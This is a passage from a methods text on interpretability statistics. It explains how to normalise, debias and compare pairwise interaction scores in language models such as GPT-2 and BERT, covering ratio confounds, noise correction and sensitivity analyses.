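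To see how much correlation the denominator could create, one can shuffle the raw scores between inputs, leave the norms in place, and repeat the analysis. The textbook's illustration similarly takes measurements of three bones and groups them in threes at random. Any correlation that remains on average over many shuffles comes from the norms. Shuffling gives close to a worst case, because it also destroys any real proportionality between score and norm. With an actual slope of 0.7, for example, only about three tenths of the norm's effect on the log scores remains after division.

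The alternative to dividing is to put the norm into the regression as a separate variable. With d for syntactic distance, the model is

$$\log s = a + b \log n + c\,d$$

Division is equivalent to fixing b at 1, and using raw scores to fixing it at 0. In the table of six inputs, the average raw score is twice as high at distance 3 as at distance 1, while the average normalised score is half as high. The regression estimates b as 0.5 and c as 0, so distance has no effect and both simpler analyses are wrong, in opposite directions. *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited* (Kronmal, 1993) recommends avoiding ratios in regressions, both as outcomes and as predictors.

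A regression that includes the norm can separate its effect from that of distance only if the norms at different distances overlap, as they do in the table, where norms of 4 and 16 occur at both distances. Including the norm can also remove part of a real effect. If a model recognises an idiom and therefore predicts its last word confidently, the recognition causes the larger norm, and adjusting for the norm hides part of the effect being studied. In such cases it is better to report the results with and without the adjustment.

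### Correcting for sampling error

An estimated interaction vector is the true vector I plus an error e from sampling a limited number of contexts. If the estimator is unbiased, the errors average zero in every coordinate, but their squares do not:

$$E\lVert I + e\rVert^2 = \lVert I\rVert^2 + E\lVert e\rVert^2$$

The last term is the total variance of the estimate, summed over all coordinates. Noise therefore raises the expected squared norm, so even a pair with no interaction gets a positive score. The table gives the root mean square of the estimated norm, assuming that the samples are independent and that a single sampled context has a total variance of 4.

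| Contexts sampled per pair | No true interaction | True interaction of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

A pair with no interaction that is sampled 25 times gets a higher score than a pair with an interaction of 0.3 that is sampled 100 times. Comparing two datasets or two networks therefore requires the same number of samples per pair, and even then the noise may differ.

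Input length affects how noisy the scores are if the budget is a fixed number of network runs per sentence. At four runs per second difference, a budget of 76,000 runs allows 100 contexts for each of the 190 pairs in a 20-token sentence, but about 15 for each of the 1,225 pairs in a 50-token sentence. With the same variance per context, noise alone would produce scores of about 0.2 in the short sentence and 0.5 in the long one. Estimators that reuse runs for several pairs reduce the noise at both lengths, but longer sentences still have more pairs to estimate.

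The size of the vocabulary also matters, because the total variance is a sum over the outputs. An error with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each of GPT-2's 50,257 outputs gives an error vector with a length of about 0.22.

Repeating the whole estimation with a different random seed allows a correction. If the two estimates are independent and unbiased, their errors are uncorrelated, so the expected dot product of the vectors equals the true squared norm. Suppose the estimates are (0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5). Averaging them gives (0.3, 0.3), with a squared norm of 0.18, while their dot product is 0.10. With R independent estimates, one averages the dot products of all distinct pairs:

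$$\widehat{\lVert I\rVert^2} = \frac{\lVert \sum_r \hat I_r\rVert^2 - \sum_r \lVert \hat I_r\rVert^2}{R(R-1)}$$

Dividing this by the squared output norm adds no bias, since the full output comes from a single run without sampling. The corrected value can be negative when the true interaction is small. These values should stay in the averages, because replacing them with zero would bring back the upward bias. For the same reason, the square root comes only after averaging over pairs or inputs.

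Each repeat must be a complete, independent sampling run. The software package of Muschalik and colleagues includes a method that reduces error by sampling selections of features in linked pairs. Samples within a run are then not independent, so only a comparison between runs gives the right variance. The package also computes exact interaction indices for small numbers of features and supplies exact results for 2,042 test cases. The exact calculation for a 10-token sentence takes only 1,024 runs of the network, so researchers can check a sampler on their own network before using it on longer text.

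This correction should come before the slope test, because noise flattens the slope. Suppose the true interaction is always 5 per cent of the norm and the noise has a length of 0.2. The estimated score is about 0.22 at a norm of 2 and about 1.02 at a norm of 20, which gives a log-log slope of 0.66 instead of the true slope of 1. If some corrected values are negative, the researcher cannot take the logarithm of every score, but can average the corrected squared scores of inputs with similar norms and fit the slope to the averages.

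### Matched comparisons and random pairs

The comparison least exposed to the choice of normaliser is between pairs in the same input, since they share an output norm. A regression can make use of this by giving each input its own constant:

$$\log s_{ij} = \alpha_i + f(d_i, d_p) + c\,d$$

Here s_ij is the score of pair j in input i, d_i is the distance between the two words, and d_p is the distance from the nearer of them to the predicted token. The constant α_i absorbs the norm, so dividing the scores by the norm does not change the estimate of c.

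The function f is necessary because pairs within one prediction can almost never be matched exactly on position. GPT-2 predicts a token that comes after both words of the pair, so d_i and d_p determine where both words are, and each prediction contains only one pair with those distances. BERT's masked token can have words on either side, so at most four pairs can share the same distances. When Singhvi and colleagues stratify their results by both distances, they are therefore comparing pairs from different predictions, almost always with different norms. The regression instead uses the whole dataset to estimate how scores usually depend on position, then compares pairs within each input after adjusting for position.

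Suppose two neighbouring, grammatically linked words score 0.60, and two unlinked words three places apart in the same sentence score 0.50. If the typical scores at those positions are 0.50 and 0.40, the linked pair scores 1.2 times the typical score and the unlinked pair 1.25 times, so the linked pair's higher raw score came from its position.

This method cannot answer every question, because some sentences contain an idiom and others do not. A researcher can instead match each idiomatic pair with perhaps ten random pairs that have the same two distances, the same sentence length and an output norm within 10 per cent of its own. These are a closer baseline than the average pair at those distances, which Singhvi and colleagues use. If both groups get the same number of samples and have similar variance, subtracting one group's scores from the other's cancels most of the noise in the squared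 scores. Redrawing the random pairs 1,000 times shows how much the result depends on which pairs are drawn.

To make a random baseline for syntax, the researcher gives each sentence the dependency tree of another sentence of the same length and recomputes the correlation, repeating this many times. This keeps the number of pairs and the norms they share, so it tests a correlation of −0.07 more fairly than a formula that treats all pairs as independent. But it cannot detect a result that comes from the norm in the denominator, because swapping the trees also breaks any link between the norm and syntax. To check for such a link, it is also worth computing the correlation between the norm and syntactic distance at each combination of positions.

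### Repeating the analysis under several normalisers

A sensitivity analysis repeats the main comparison under every defensible choice. Two scales (centred logits and probabilities) and four treatments of size (no division, the output norm, the change from the empty input, and the norm as a separate variable) give eight analyses. All eight can use the same network runs if the researcher computes the second differences on both scales before discarding the outputs. A second stand-in doubles the number of analyses and needs new runs, but any comparison between networks should include one.

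When the output is a single number, one can also vary whether the scores keep their signs. Binder and colleagues describe how Integrated Gradients, a heatmap method, failed a test of sensitivity to a network's parameters when researchers discarded the signs of its scores, but passed when they kept them.

A majority among the eight results means little because they are not independent. If the effect has the same sign in all of them, the choice of normaliser probably doesn't explain the finding. If the sign changes, the slope test and the correlation between norm and distance usually show why. In the table of six inputs, they would show that large norms go with long distances and that the raw scores grow only with the square root of the norm. The researcher should also choose the main analysis before seeing the results, since running eight analyses gives eight chances of finding a significant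 result.

To repeat these checks, other researchers need a paper to include the raw scores, the output norm and the change from the empty input for every prediction. They also need the length of each input, the stand-in, the output scale, the number of contexts sampled and the variance between repeated estimates. For a vector output, they need to know whether the norm was taken before or after averaging over contexts.

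### Choosing a normaliser for each aim

Suppose two networks predict the same words from the same text, and a researcher has interaction scores from both networks for 500 sentences. The scores are in centred logits and have been corrected for noise.

Raw scores are enough to find which two words interact most in one sentence, because ranking pairs within a single input doesn't require a divisor.

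Researchers who want to know whether idioms interact more than other phrases across sentences would first run the slope test. Suppose the slope is 0.6, with an interval from 0.5 to 0.7, and norms are typically twice as large in the sentences with idioms. Dividing by the norm would then lower the idioms' scores by about 24 per cent relative to the others and could hide a real effect of that size. It would be better to match idioms with random pairs and enter the norm as a separate variable. If the slope were 0.95, the distortion would be only 3 per cent, and division would be acceptable. In that case, if the network gives a large output for a row of stand-ins, the change from the empty input would be the better divisor, provided that change also passes the slope test.

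To compare how additive the two networks are, the researcher should divide the average size of each network's interactions by the average size of its separate effects, measured on the same sentences. If a different stand-in changes which network has the larger ratio, the data do not support a claim about which network is more additive.
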